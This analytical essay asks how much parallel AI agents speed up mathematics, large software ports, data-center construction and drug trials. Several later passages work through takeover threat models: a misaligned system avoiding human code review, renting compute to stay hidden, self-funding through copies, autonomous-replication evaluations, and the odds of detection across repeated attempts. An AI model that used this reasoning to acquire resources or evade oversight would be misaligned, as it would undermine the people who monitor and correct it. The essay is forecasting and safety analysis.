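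If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, their combined running time was about 100 years. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

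OpenAI's account doesn't give the length of the successful line of reasoning. It can't have taken more than 88 hours of running time, but it could have been much shorter. Perhaps one agent found nearly all of the proof and the others explored dead ends. In that case the large team mainly provided many attempts, and a single lucky agent could have done as well. Or the proof may combine partial results from hundreds of agents, none of which could have produced it alone. The published totals fit either possibility.

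OpenAI also reports no attempt at the same problem with a smaller team, so nobody can calculate a speedup. The Euler result is the closest comparison, but that problem was easier and the agents had no earlier solution to build on. OpenAI also switched to a better version of its model during the run, which may have mattered more than the number of agents.

A much smaller effort produced a related result at about the same time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, showed that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* covers the dispute that followed over the origins of OpenAI's proof. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair solved that version of the Euler problem first, but denies having seen their work.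 It started its own effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and the rumour turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Their result weakens the case that progress on such problems needs thousands of agents, although Navier–Stokes itself may have been harder.

Checking a new result seems to divide more easily than finding one. After Claude found a new result related to the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, it gave the checking to subagents. Anthropic reports that the subagents reviewed the proofs, looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and proved it again from scratch. These jobs can all be done at the same time.

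### Solving a stated problem and finding new concepts

The Navier–Stokes proof shows that the age of a problem is a poor guide to how long an AI team needs to solve it. The agents needed less than four days, ninety years after the French mathematician Jean Leray's 1934 work on the equations. This supports the reply that AI can do work in less calendar time even if it would take humans years of sequential thought.

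But the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could use the concepts that mathematicians had developed over those ninety years. Some of that development may have been as serial as Soares thinks, in which case people had already done the slow part. Separating the agents' contribution from that of earlier mathematicians would require knowing which older ideas the proof depends on and how long the agents would have needed to invent them.

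The problem also had an exact statement, published by the Clay Institute in 2000, and Lean could confirm the answer. OpenAI could therefore give the same question to thousands of agents and recognise a correct answer. Nobody could have assigned general relativity in this way before Einstein, because much of his achievement was to find the concepts in which to state the theory. Safety research has a similar difficulty, because researchers disagree about what a solution would look like and no program can check a proposed framework. If the framework is wrong, a large team may build years' worth of work on it before anyone notices.

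The history of the classification of finite simple groups suggests that people can divide the work of building a theory once someone has found a strategy. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed a way to identify simple groups. Mathematicians would pick a symmetry that undoes itself when applied twice, then study which other symmetries can be applied before or after it with the same result. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group apart from the most basic ones has such a symmetry, so the strategy could apply to all of them. Many mathematicians could then work on different cases. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat the classification as an example of mathematical collaboration across countries and generations.

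The classification still took decades, and one large case remained unproved for more than twenty years after mathematicians announced that the proof was complete. The history doesn't show how much of that time was unavoidable. Mathematicians had to train students, wait for papers to appear and persuade others to take on long cases, and AI copies could skip most of that. They might still need the time it took to find Brauer's strategy or something equally useful.

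A more direct test would be to train a model only on texts written before some major new concept, then ask teams of different numbers of copies to work on the problems that led to it. If a hundred copies found the concept much sooner than one copy, Soares's claim would look weaker for AI than for people. If every team took about as long, or none found it, adding copies would be a poor way to speed up this part of research. For general relativity, the training texts would have to date from before 1915, and there may be too few of them to train a model capable enough for the result to be informative.

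## Software systems: what teams of coding agents have built and where they had to wait

Software is harder to check than a computer-checked proof but easier to check than an answer to an open theoretical question. Developers can run a test suite, a set of small programs that check whether a larger one behaves correctly, but tests can't show whether the design is good. In June 2025, Anthropic wrote in *How we built our multi-agent research system* that most coding tasks had fewer truly parallelizable parts than research did, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with each other in real time. Over the next fifteen months, engineers put teams of agents to work on four programs of at least 100,000 lines each.

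| Program | Agents at once | Time | Cost of running the agents | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | just under $20,000 | 100,000 lines |
| FastRender, a web browser | about 2,000 at peak | about 1 week | trillions of tokens | over 1 million lines |
| Bun | about 64 at peak | 11 days | about $165,000 | about 780,000 lines |
| Copilot runtime | a team run by one engineer | 14.5 weeks | about $120,000 | over 800,000 lines |

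Without a matching run by a single agent, nobody can calculate how much time the extra agents saved. The engineers' accounts are more useful for showing where the agents interfered with each other.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler without internet access. It can compile Linux for three families of processors. A short program started a new session whenever one ended. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session lasted under three hours if all 16 agents ran throughout. In each new session, the agent had to spend time reading notes and progress files from earlier sessions.

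There was no lead agent. An agent claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second one choose another. This worked well at first because many separate tests were failing and each agent could fix a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile.

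Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, a long-established C compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to be in Claude's share of the files. Different agents could now find different bugs at the same time, though some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair.

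The kernel had looked like a chain of faults, each hiding the next. Much of that chain came from how Carlini tested the compiler, because a single test of the whole kernel showed every agent the same failure. Anyone who measured the serial fraction before the new test existed would have concluded that extra agents were almost useless for this work.

The compiler has serious limits. Its output runs more slowly than GCC's with every optimization turned off, and it relies on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed. In his review, Lattner treats AI coding as automating implementation, which makes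 design and long-term maintenance more important.

### Thousands of agents and a web browser

Wilson Lin, an engineer at the AI coding company Cursor, tried to build a web browser from scratch. The task overwhelmed a single agent, according to *Towards self-driving codebases*, Plushcap's summary of a Cursor article. Cursor's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that the company's first instinct was to avoid planning ahead, which seemed too rigid for a large project. Instead, agents of equal rank chose their own tasks and locked whatever they were working on.

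The agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026) adds that the agents became risk-averse and made small, safe changes because none of them was responsible for the difficult parts. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes the replacement system, in which planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished.

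Agents also had to wait because Cursor required every change to be free of errors before they could add it to the shared code. One small mistake in a part that everyone used could stop the whole team, and many agents would try to fix it at once. Progress was faster when Cursor tolerated a small, steady rate of errors that other agents soon corrected. But someone then has to repair a version thoroughly before release, and that repair can't begin until the features are in place.

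In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. When Willison tried the browser, the pages were readable but had obvious glitches. FastRender shows that a very large team of agents can spend a week producing code that mostly fits together, but not that it can finish a browser people would want to use.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

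Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was testing his employer's model.

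Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Agents produced a second document on how long each piece of data should stay in memory, then translated three files as a trial. When Sumner started them on all 1,448 files, they began hiding or deleting one another's unsaved work within two minutes. There wasn't enough disk space to give every agent its own copy of the project, so Sumner made four copies, had 16 agents share each one, and banned the commands that had caused the damage. The agents still shared a disk, and one slow search could freeze it for minutes.

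Writing the code took little of the time, according to the log of changes. In the first nine hours of 4 May, the agents added more than 750,000 lines of code, none of which worked yet. Before it could compile, they had to rearrange parts of the program that depended on each other in a circle. That revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which 64 agents divided among themselves. Once the program compiled, it crashed on startup, and most of the tests had to wait until the agents had fixed the crash. The first run on the test servers found failures in 972 test files. That number fell to 23 in two days. Linux passed every test a day and a half later, and Windows took almost another day.

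Each stage contained plenty of work that could be done in parallel, but the stages had to happen in order. The agents saved 3,806 sets of changes on 6 May, when they were working through compiler errors, and only 55 on 10 May, when few failures remained. This count is a crude measure, since a set can contain one line or thousands. Still, doubling the number of agents would probably have saved far more time on 6 May than on 10 May.

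For each agent that wrote code, at least two others checked it for mistakes. These reviewers saw the changes without the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. The finished version passed the whole test suite, which makes over a million checks, without skipping or deleting any tests. It fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since repaired.

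The eleven days ended when Sumner merged the new code into the main version. Eight weeks later, after eleven rounds of security review, the team still offered the Rust version only as a preview.

### Replacing Copilot's runtime one piece at a time

GitHub's Copilot runtime manages sessions, tools and calls to AI models for the company's coding assistant. Stephen Toub led its move from TypeScript to Rust while teammates reviewed the work and built the software that connects other programs to the runtime, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate program, and up to 21 times as fast when it ran inside another program. Toub describes the migration himself in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). *Making the migration affordable*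 (Downie, 2026) quotes his estimate that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

GitHub replaced its code piece by piece, whereas Sumner had replaced everything at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub used 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before accepting. That works out to an average of over 6,000 lines per pull request. A software bridge let the old and new parts call each other, so the company could keep releasing new versions during the migration.

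The two ports produced about the same amount of Rust, but GitHub's took nine times as long. The incremental method probably accounts for part of the difference, because each new piece had to work with the remaining old code and pass human review. Toub's colleagues were also expanding the runtime during the port, and the company may have had little reason to hurry. In addition, GitHub's port was already in use by the end of its 14.5 weeks, while the eleven days for Bun don't include the weeks of checking that followed.

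### Why an existing program makes the work easier to divide

When agents translate an existing program, most of the design questions are already settled. An agent translating one of Bun's files could see from the Zig version what every function in the other files would do, so it could call those functions in its own code before anyone had translated them. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem could similarly use a lemma before anyone had proved it.

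Tests help in a different way, by splitting a vague aim, such as making the compiler work, into hundreds of separate failures. They also let an agent check whether it has succeeded without a person looking. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, considers Bun's tests crucial to the port. They were written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. The compiler and the browser had no old code to translate, but C and the web both have published standards, and other compilers and browsers provide correct results for comparison.

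This makes it risky to generalize from the best-known builds. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) includes rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord as well as Bun and Copilot in its list. Companies seem to be giving agents the large projects whose results are easiest to check, which is sensible but leaves less evidence about new designs.

In a new design, early decisions restrict later work. Suppose fifty agents are building an online shop, and on the first day one of them decides that each product has a single price. The others write the shopping basket, invoices and sales reports on that basis. If the owner later wants to sell in several currencies, all of those parts have to change. Agents porting an old shop could have checked the original on the first day, but in a new one the mistake may stay hidden until somebody asks for the feature. This is one reason for Brooks's advice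 to let one or two people make the design decisions. The fantasy games that up to 80 agents built for Anthropic had no original to follow, and all of them were bad.

Smaller jobs show a similar difference. Microsoft spent ten months using a coding agent on .NET, a widely used set of programming tools with millions of lines of code. According to daily.dev's summary, the team accepted 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests. The agent succeeded on 84.7% of cleanup tasks but only 54.5% of tasks to improve performance, and it struggled with architectural decisions. Proper setup instructions raised the overall success rate from 41.7% to about 71%, so some of the failures came from missing information rather than poor judgement.

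The large builds show that some coding projects contain thousands of separate jobs, at least when there is a clear standard of success. This limits Anthropic's 2025 statement about coding but doesn't refute it, because the statement was about most coding tasks, and most are small. In tests by Li and colleagues, coding products were usually slower with sub-agents. Both this finding and the large builds fit Cotra's suggestion that longer projects are easier to divide.

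### How much work remains for people

In each of these projects, a person chose the goal, set up the agents' instructions and decided when the result was good enough. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how the amount of such work depends on the size of the task. Suppose a task consists of E decisions. A share ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably infer what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person's total effort is:

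H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The other three terms are the effort per decision spent checking the agent's work (c_v), correcting it (c_c) and dividing the task into pieces (c_d). In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel and the person spends 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one decision. A better agent that catches most of its own mistakes reduces this to 0.36. But with either agent, a task twice as large needs twice as much human effort. Liang concludes that human effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms are zero.

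Liang acknowledges that the straight-line relationship comes almost directly from the assumptions. The simulations work out what those assumptions imply, so they aren't evidence that real projects behave this way. Liang compares ν with the serial fraction in Amdahl's law, but human effort that grows with the project isn't necessarily serial, since ten people can each answer a tenth of the agents' questions.

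Liang therefore adds a second model, in which n people, each with their own agents, share the work:

time = c × E/n + (β + γ × τ) × n

Here c is the human effort per decision, β is the cost of keeping people's plans consistent, τ is how productive each person's agents are, and γ is the cost of combining what the agents produce. For 5,000 decisions without AI, the best team has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, the best team has 18 people and takes 55 units, which is less than twice as fast. This result depends largely on the assumption that people have to combine everything the agents produce. If agents did that work and γ were zero, 32 people would finish in 32 units.

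The port of Bun seems to violate two assumptions in Liang's model. Liang treats decisions as roughly independent, but Sumner's three-hour conversation produced rules that agents applied to 1,448 files. Liang also assumes that people must inspect a fixed share of the output, but Bun's tests and reviewing agents did most of the checking. Sumner still watched the work for most of the eleven days, though a program twice the size probably wouldn't have taken him twice as long. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if agents learn to do novel work during a task, since they would then need fewer answers as the task went on.

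The model doesn't cover an AI system that pursues its own goals, because such a system doesn't need anyone to specify what it should do. Liang nevertheless concludes that misaligned AI would be slow to develop new capabilities but dangerously good at using existing knowledge, such as known cyberattacks. The claim about existing knowledge is plausible, because familiar work has a known method and is easier to divide. The claim about new capabilities also depends on insights having to come one after another, even for a machine. Liang asserts this but doesn't derive it from the equation, which only measures human effort.

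### More code without many more releases

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

The constant share of reversals is reassuring about obvious faults, but it leaves out faults that nobody has noticed and still means about twice as many reversals in total. Developers who have been told to double their output can also divide the same work into smaller pull requests. The firm's reviewers must have found more time, spent less of it on each change or used AI to help, and the number of pull requests alone doesn't show which.

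MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. The natural explanation is that writing code is only one of the steps before a release. If coding takes 36% of the time from idea to release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while the other steps take as long as before, the whole process becomes 1.3 times as fast. This matches the 30% rise, but it assumes that the steps happen in sequence and that 180% more activity means coding is 2.8 times as fast.

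The gap could have other causes. Many teams release on a fixed schedule, so each release may contain more changes. Developers may use agents for extra tests, tidying and experiments that they never intended to publish. Agents may write longer code or save their changes more often, which raises activity without producing more software. Some of the additional work may not have reached a release yet. The 180% figure is the top of a range, so comparing it with an increase of 30% exaggerates the typical gap. Slow review is less likely to explain why downloads responded so weakly, since reviewing software faster doesn't give users more need for it.

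The .NET team found that the limiting step had moved from writing code to reviewing it. In a sample of 120 pull requests by GitHub's coding agent, Amplifying found a median time to acceptance of 12 minutes without human review and 74 minutes with it. People probably choose the more difficult changes to review, so review may not have caused the whole difference. An extra hour is a short delay for one change, but it would add about four days to a chain of a hundred changes that each had to wait for the one before.

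### Which waits would disappear without human review

A system that worked without human approval would not have to wait for reviewers, meetings, office hours or release dates. It could also skip work that mainly serves people, such as making code easy for new employees to understand. If the gap between coding activity and releases comes mostly from these steps, company statistics would greatly underestimate how fast such a system could build software for its own use.

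Human approval took up little of the port of Bun before the merge, but getting the code to compile, start and pass its tests took ten of the eleven days. A system without reviewers would still have to run those tests in the same order. It would also need another way to find faults that appear only in real use. The 19 bugs the port introduced got past both the reviewing agents and the full test suite. One such fault might not matter in a program that can restart, but it could expose a system that is trying to stay hidden.

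Developers are already giving up part of this check. Jovanović points out that nobody at GitHub read all 800,000 lines of the new Copilot runtime. Reading less of the code makes large builds faster, but it leaves fewer people able to notice if a misaligned agent has added something harmful.

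## Acquiring infrastructure and doing physical work: which steps extra copies can shorten

Software that agents write without human review still needs computers to run on. A developer or a misaligned AI system that wants more computing power has to get the money to pay for it, and beyond a certain scale somebody also has to build data centers, power plants and chip factories. Much of this is office work that copies can share. A thousand copies can look for sites, compare suppliers, negotiate prices and run small online businesses at the same time. But extra copies do little to speed up a permit office, a construction crew or a cargo ship, and they can't shorten the wait when a lender wants to see a year of accounts.

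### How long the main steps take

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives estimates from about mid-2025 of how long each way of getting computing power takes from plan to use. GPUs are the chips that do most of the computation in AI.

| Way of getting computing power | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
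| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Upgrading a chip factory takes two years, most of it spent waiting for manufacturing equipment. The equipment comes largely from the company ASML and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Engineers then install it and adjust it until enough of the chips work. Constructing a new factory in the United States took about two and a half years on average between 2010 and 2020, and permits can add years to that.

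Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) uses satellite images and permits to track the largest American data centers. The time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, enough for about a million homes, ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though some of these dates were forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites. The two figures are compatible because a site can start operating long before it reaches full size.

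Getting electricity to a data center often takes longer than putting up the building. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* gives 18 to 24 months for the building's shell in most American markets. A 2026 report by the property company JLL puts the average wait for grid power at four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. During that time the utility studies the new load, plans upgrades, buys equipment, builds lines and substations, and gets regulators' approval.

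New power plants wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) found that the typical plant built in 2024 took 55 months to go from requesting a connection to commercial operation, compared with 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. The wait may have started to shorten. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median of 4.8 years for projects that began operating in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

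### The longest chain in a data-center project

These figures are enough for a rough dependency graph of building a large data center that relies on the grid. In the table, the times for grid power, the shell and the GPUs come from the sources above. The installation time is the 150 days that Epoch AI assumes between a finished roof and first operation. The other three durations are guesses.

| Step | Months | Waits for | Earliest start | Slack |
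|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Choose a site, design it, raise money | 6 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| B. Get grid power | 48 | A | 6 | 0 |
| C. Get building permits | 6 | A | 6 | 16 |
| D. Build the shell | 21 | C | 12 | 16 |
| E. Buy GPUs | 6 | A | 6 | 37 |
| F. Install equipment | 5 | D and E | 33 | 16 |
| G. Switch on and test | 1 | B and F | 54 | 0 |

The project takes 55 months, and the critical path runs through the grid connection. Unlimited office work might cut step A from six months to one, but no further, because landowners and banks still need time to answer. That would shorten the project by five months, or 9%. Buying the GPUs faster would not shorten it at all, because that step has more than three years of slack.

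Some of the utility's 48 months is office work too. Suppose a third of that time goes to studies and paperwork that AI could do almost immediately. The whole project would then take 34 months, and the building would also be on the critical path, so speeding up the utility further wouldn't help unless the building went faster too. But the utility would have to trust the copies doing this work with its grid, and the developer's copies can't approve their own application. According to the American Public Power Association, many grid operators are already adopting automation and AI to speed up connection studies for power plants.

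Changing the plan can save more time than speeding up its steps. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which was designed to start on power from its own gas plant and connect to the grid later. In the example, a power plant that takes 30 months would let the data center switch on without waiting for the grid connection. The project would then take 39 months, with the building as the longest branch. This saves 16 months, about three times as much as unlimited office work saves on the original plan. Copies could help a great deal by finding such a plan, but one good planner might find it too.

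A large team may be more useful for finding a site with a short wait for grid power. The four-year wait is an average, and waits vary by state. If they were spread evenly between one and seven years, the shortest wait among ten randomly chosen sites would average about a year and a half. The grid would usually stop being the bottleneck, and the project would again take about 39 months. This only works if the developer can learn the wait before committing to a site, and if rivals with their own copies haven't already taken the sites with the shortest waits.

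Submitting many applications to find a site could also make the queues worse. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the power-plant capacity they had asked to connect to the American grid between 2000 and 2020, and only 13% was operating. The American Public Power Association also reports that the backlog peaked at nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023. Agents make applications much easier to write. If every developer applied at ten sites to use one, grid operators would have ten times as many requests to study, and everybody might wait longer.

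Opening a site in stages makes some of its computing power available sooner. In late 2025 Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater data center would start its first phase in March 2026 and be fully operational in September 2027. On that schedule, computers in the first building could run for a year and a half while crews finish the rest. Builders may still want to do some of the work in sequence, because they can learn from problems in the first building what to change in later ones.

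### Renting capacity that already exists

A developer can skip almost the whole chain by renting existing computers. Epoch AI's mid-2025 account of lead times describes cloud companies that let customers reserve hundreds or low thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, sometimes with only a few hours' notice. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 GPUs running for two months could do a training run about the size of the one used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024.

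GPU supply limits this. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then, providers had sold out of every type of GPU available on demand, and customers were keeping the ones they had. At the March price, a thousand H100s cost about $21 million a year, and a million would cost about $21 billion if that many were available. Epoch AI estimated that customers had received the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s by late 2025. A million would be about 7% of that total, most of which other companies were already using.

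Buying an existing data center can give one buyer computing power within months instead of years, but it doesn't add to the world's supply either. A thousand copies can search for spare capacity and bid on all of it at once. Once that spare capacity is gone, they mostly have to outbid people who are using the machines for something else, or wait for new ones.

A misaligned system trying to stay hidden would have another reason to rent rather than build, because it would be very hard to build a large data center without anyone asking who it was for. Around 3,000 people were working at the Abilene site in July 2025, and a large data center's cooling equipment is visible from space.

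### Earning money and getting investment

Copies can easily share out online work, but adding more of them helps only if each one makes a profit. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for an agent to pay its own way over some period:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failures and retries

One AI system reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run under some settings. If each copy has total costs of $24 a day and earns $30, a thousand copies would make a profit of $6,000 a day, enough to rent about 106 H100s at the March price. If each copy earned only $20, they would lose $4,000 a day.

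Growing from profits is also sequential, because a group has to earn money before it can reinvest it. If each new copy needs $720 in advance to cover a month's running costs, a group that reinvests everything grows by 0.83% a day. At that rate, growing from a thousand copies to a million would take about two years and three months. With ten times the profit per copy, it would take less than three months. In both cases, starting with more copies helps less than raising the profit on each one. If the copies sell similar services, they would probably push prices down long before the group reached a million.

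The evidence that agents can support themselves is thin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test with real freelance projects, on which the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time in 2025. That figure is badly out of date, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. But the index supplies the projects, while a business has to find customers, persuade them to pay a seller with no history, and keep its costs below its prices. Extra copies can contact a thousand customers at once, but they can't shorten the years it takes to build a record of reliable service.

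Investors usually have to fund a large data center. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site costs around $30 billion, which the thousand copies in the example would need more than 13,000 years to earn. It argues that investors will usually wait to see what one stage earned before putting perhaps ten times more into the next. Larger projects also take longer to build, and Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar collection of computers around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

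This forecast depends on investors waiting for actual revenue. Epoch AI accepts that better tests of a model's economic value could let investors decide earlier, and a government might pay for everything at once. Agents could help with the tests, but they can't supply sales figures before customers have used the product.

### What tests of autonomous replication measure

An early METR definition of autonomous replication described a system that could make money, use it to get more computers, and install and improve copies of itself on them. Each step depends on the one before, though a system with stolen money or computers might skip the first or second.

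The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tested simplified versions of these steps, such as buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 tasks, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to those computers. The institute thought models were unlikely to manage the whole sequence in real conditions, but models have improved a lot in the year since.

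These tests measure whether a model can do a step, but not how long the step takes in the world or how much money and hardware a successful model could get. Passing a simplified test of buying one server is little evidence that a model could buy ten thousand when providers are sold out. A high score would still be worrying, because a system that needs only one outside copy can avoid every slow step in the data-center example.

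Repeated attempts are also riskier here than in mathematics, where a failed proof only wastes some computation. A failed purchase might lead a provider to block every copy. The institute points out that a model would have to complete several actions in a row without anyone detecting it. If each attempt had a 2% chance of alerting people, and one alert led them to stop the whole effort, a hundred attempts would go unnoticed only 13% of the time.

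### A drug trial after AI has designed the drug

Drug development also combines work that copies can share with waits that they can't shorten. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, designed rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company has gone from nothing to a drug candidate in as little as 9 to 18 months. After that, he says, "you're moving with the speed of traffic," apparently meaning at the same pace as other drug developers.

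The final trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients. Insilico gave the first patient a dose in September 2026. The company's plan as Proffitt reports it, with that starting date, has four stages:

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol the patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
| Treat the last patients and get results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 |
| Prepare the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 |
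| Regulator's review | March to September 2030 | 6 |

This adds up to four years. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if things go well, according to Insilico's September announcement. Unlimited office work might remove the three months of preparation and about one month of analysis, which would save 8% of the total time.

Enrolment takes more than half the time, and many sites can enrol patients at once. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals and clinics, so on average each would enrol one patient every four months. A hundred sites, each recruiting at that rate, would finish in 13 months instead of 26. Copies could search for eligible patients and prepare contracts with more hospitals, but doctors would still have to examine the patients, and the patients would have to agree to take part.

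Each patient then takes the drug or the placebo for 52 weeks, and extra copies cannot shorten that year. Other companies face the same wait. The main trial of nerandomilast, which American regulators approved for the same disease in October 2025, had 1,177 patients and continued until the last of them had been treated for 52 weeks (AJMC, 2025).

The choice of 52 weeks depends partly on how much risk people will accept when they approve a drug. In an earlier trial of rentosertib, Insilico Medicine (2026) measured an average improvement of 98.4 millilitres in lung capacity after 12 weeks in the group that took 60 milligrams once a day. Twelve weeks may be enough to see a change, but it can't show whether the benefit lasts a year or whether side effects appear after six months. If people decide they need a year of evidence before approving the drug, collecting it takes a year.

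### Waits that different rules or better tools could shorten

Some waits come mainly from rules, and changing the rules could remove them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The American drug regulator held a key meeting about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. An AI system that analysed the results in a minute would not have shortened the notice period.

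Texas connects new power plants to the grid about two years faster than the rest of the country because it lets them connect under simpler terms, according to a summary of a proposed law on the website of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Texas added roughly 43 gigawatts this way between 2020 and 2024, while PJM, a grid twice the size, added 18. The summary argues for extending the Texas approach, so it probably gives little attention to other reasons for the difference, such as cheaper land or easier building. Still, the typical wait to connect has risen from 22 months in 2008 to 55 months, and it seems unlikely that most of the increase comes from lines and substations becoming harder to build.

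The company xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days after being told it would take two years, so normal construction times include a lot of delay that isn't physically necessary. Epoch AI adds that xAI may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them, so it may have saved some of the time by not waiting for approval.

Waits that depend on physical processes are harder to shorten, but better tools can change the process. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computational biology more than drug development, because researchers can do the first two by reasoning or simulation. If a simulation or a blood test could predict how a patient's lungs would change over a year, later trials might be much shorter. The rentosertib trial will collect data on patients' proteins that could help researchers make such predictions. But researchers would first have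 to compare the predictions with patients' actual outcomes, which means waiting for some full-length trials to finish.

Robots could do the same for construction. No crowd of engineers could improve the robot factory in Trammell's example in ten minutes, but Trammell thinks better robots might later let people redesign and rebuild such a factory much faster. The time saved would depend on which steps the robots speed up. In the example of a data center with its own gas plant, robots that halved the time for the building's shell would save only two months, because the power plant would then be the longest branch. If they also halved the time for the plant, the project would take about 28 months instead of 39. Building the robot factories and manufacturing the robots would take time, so the first projects would gain much less than later ones.
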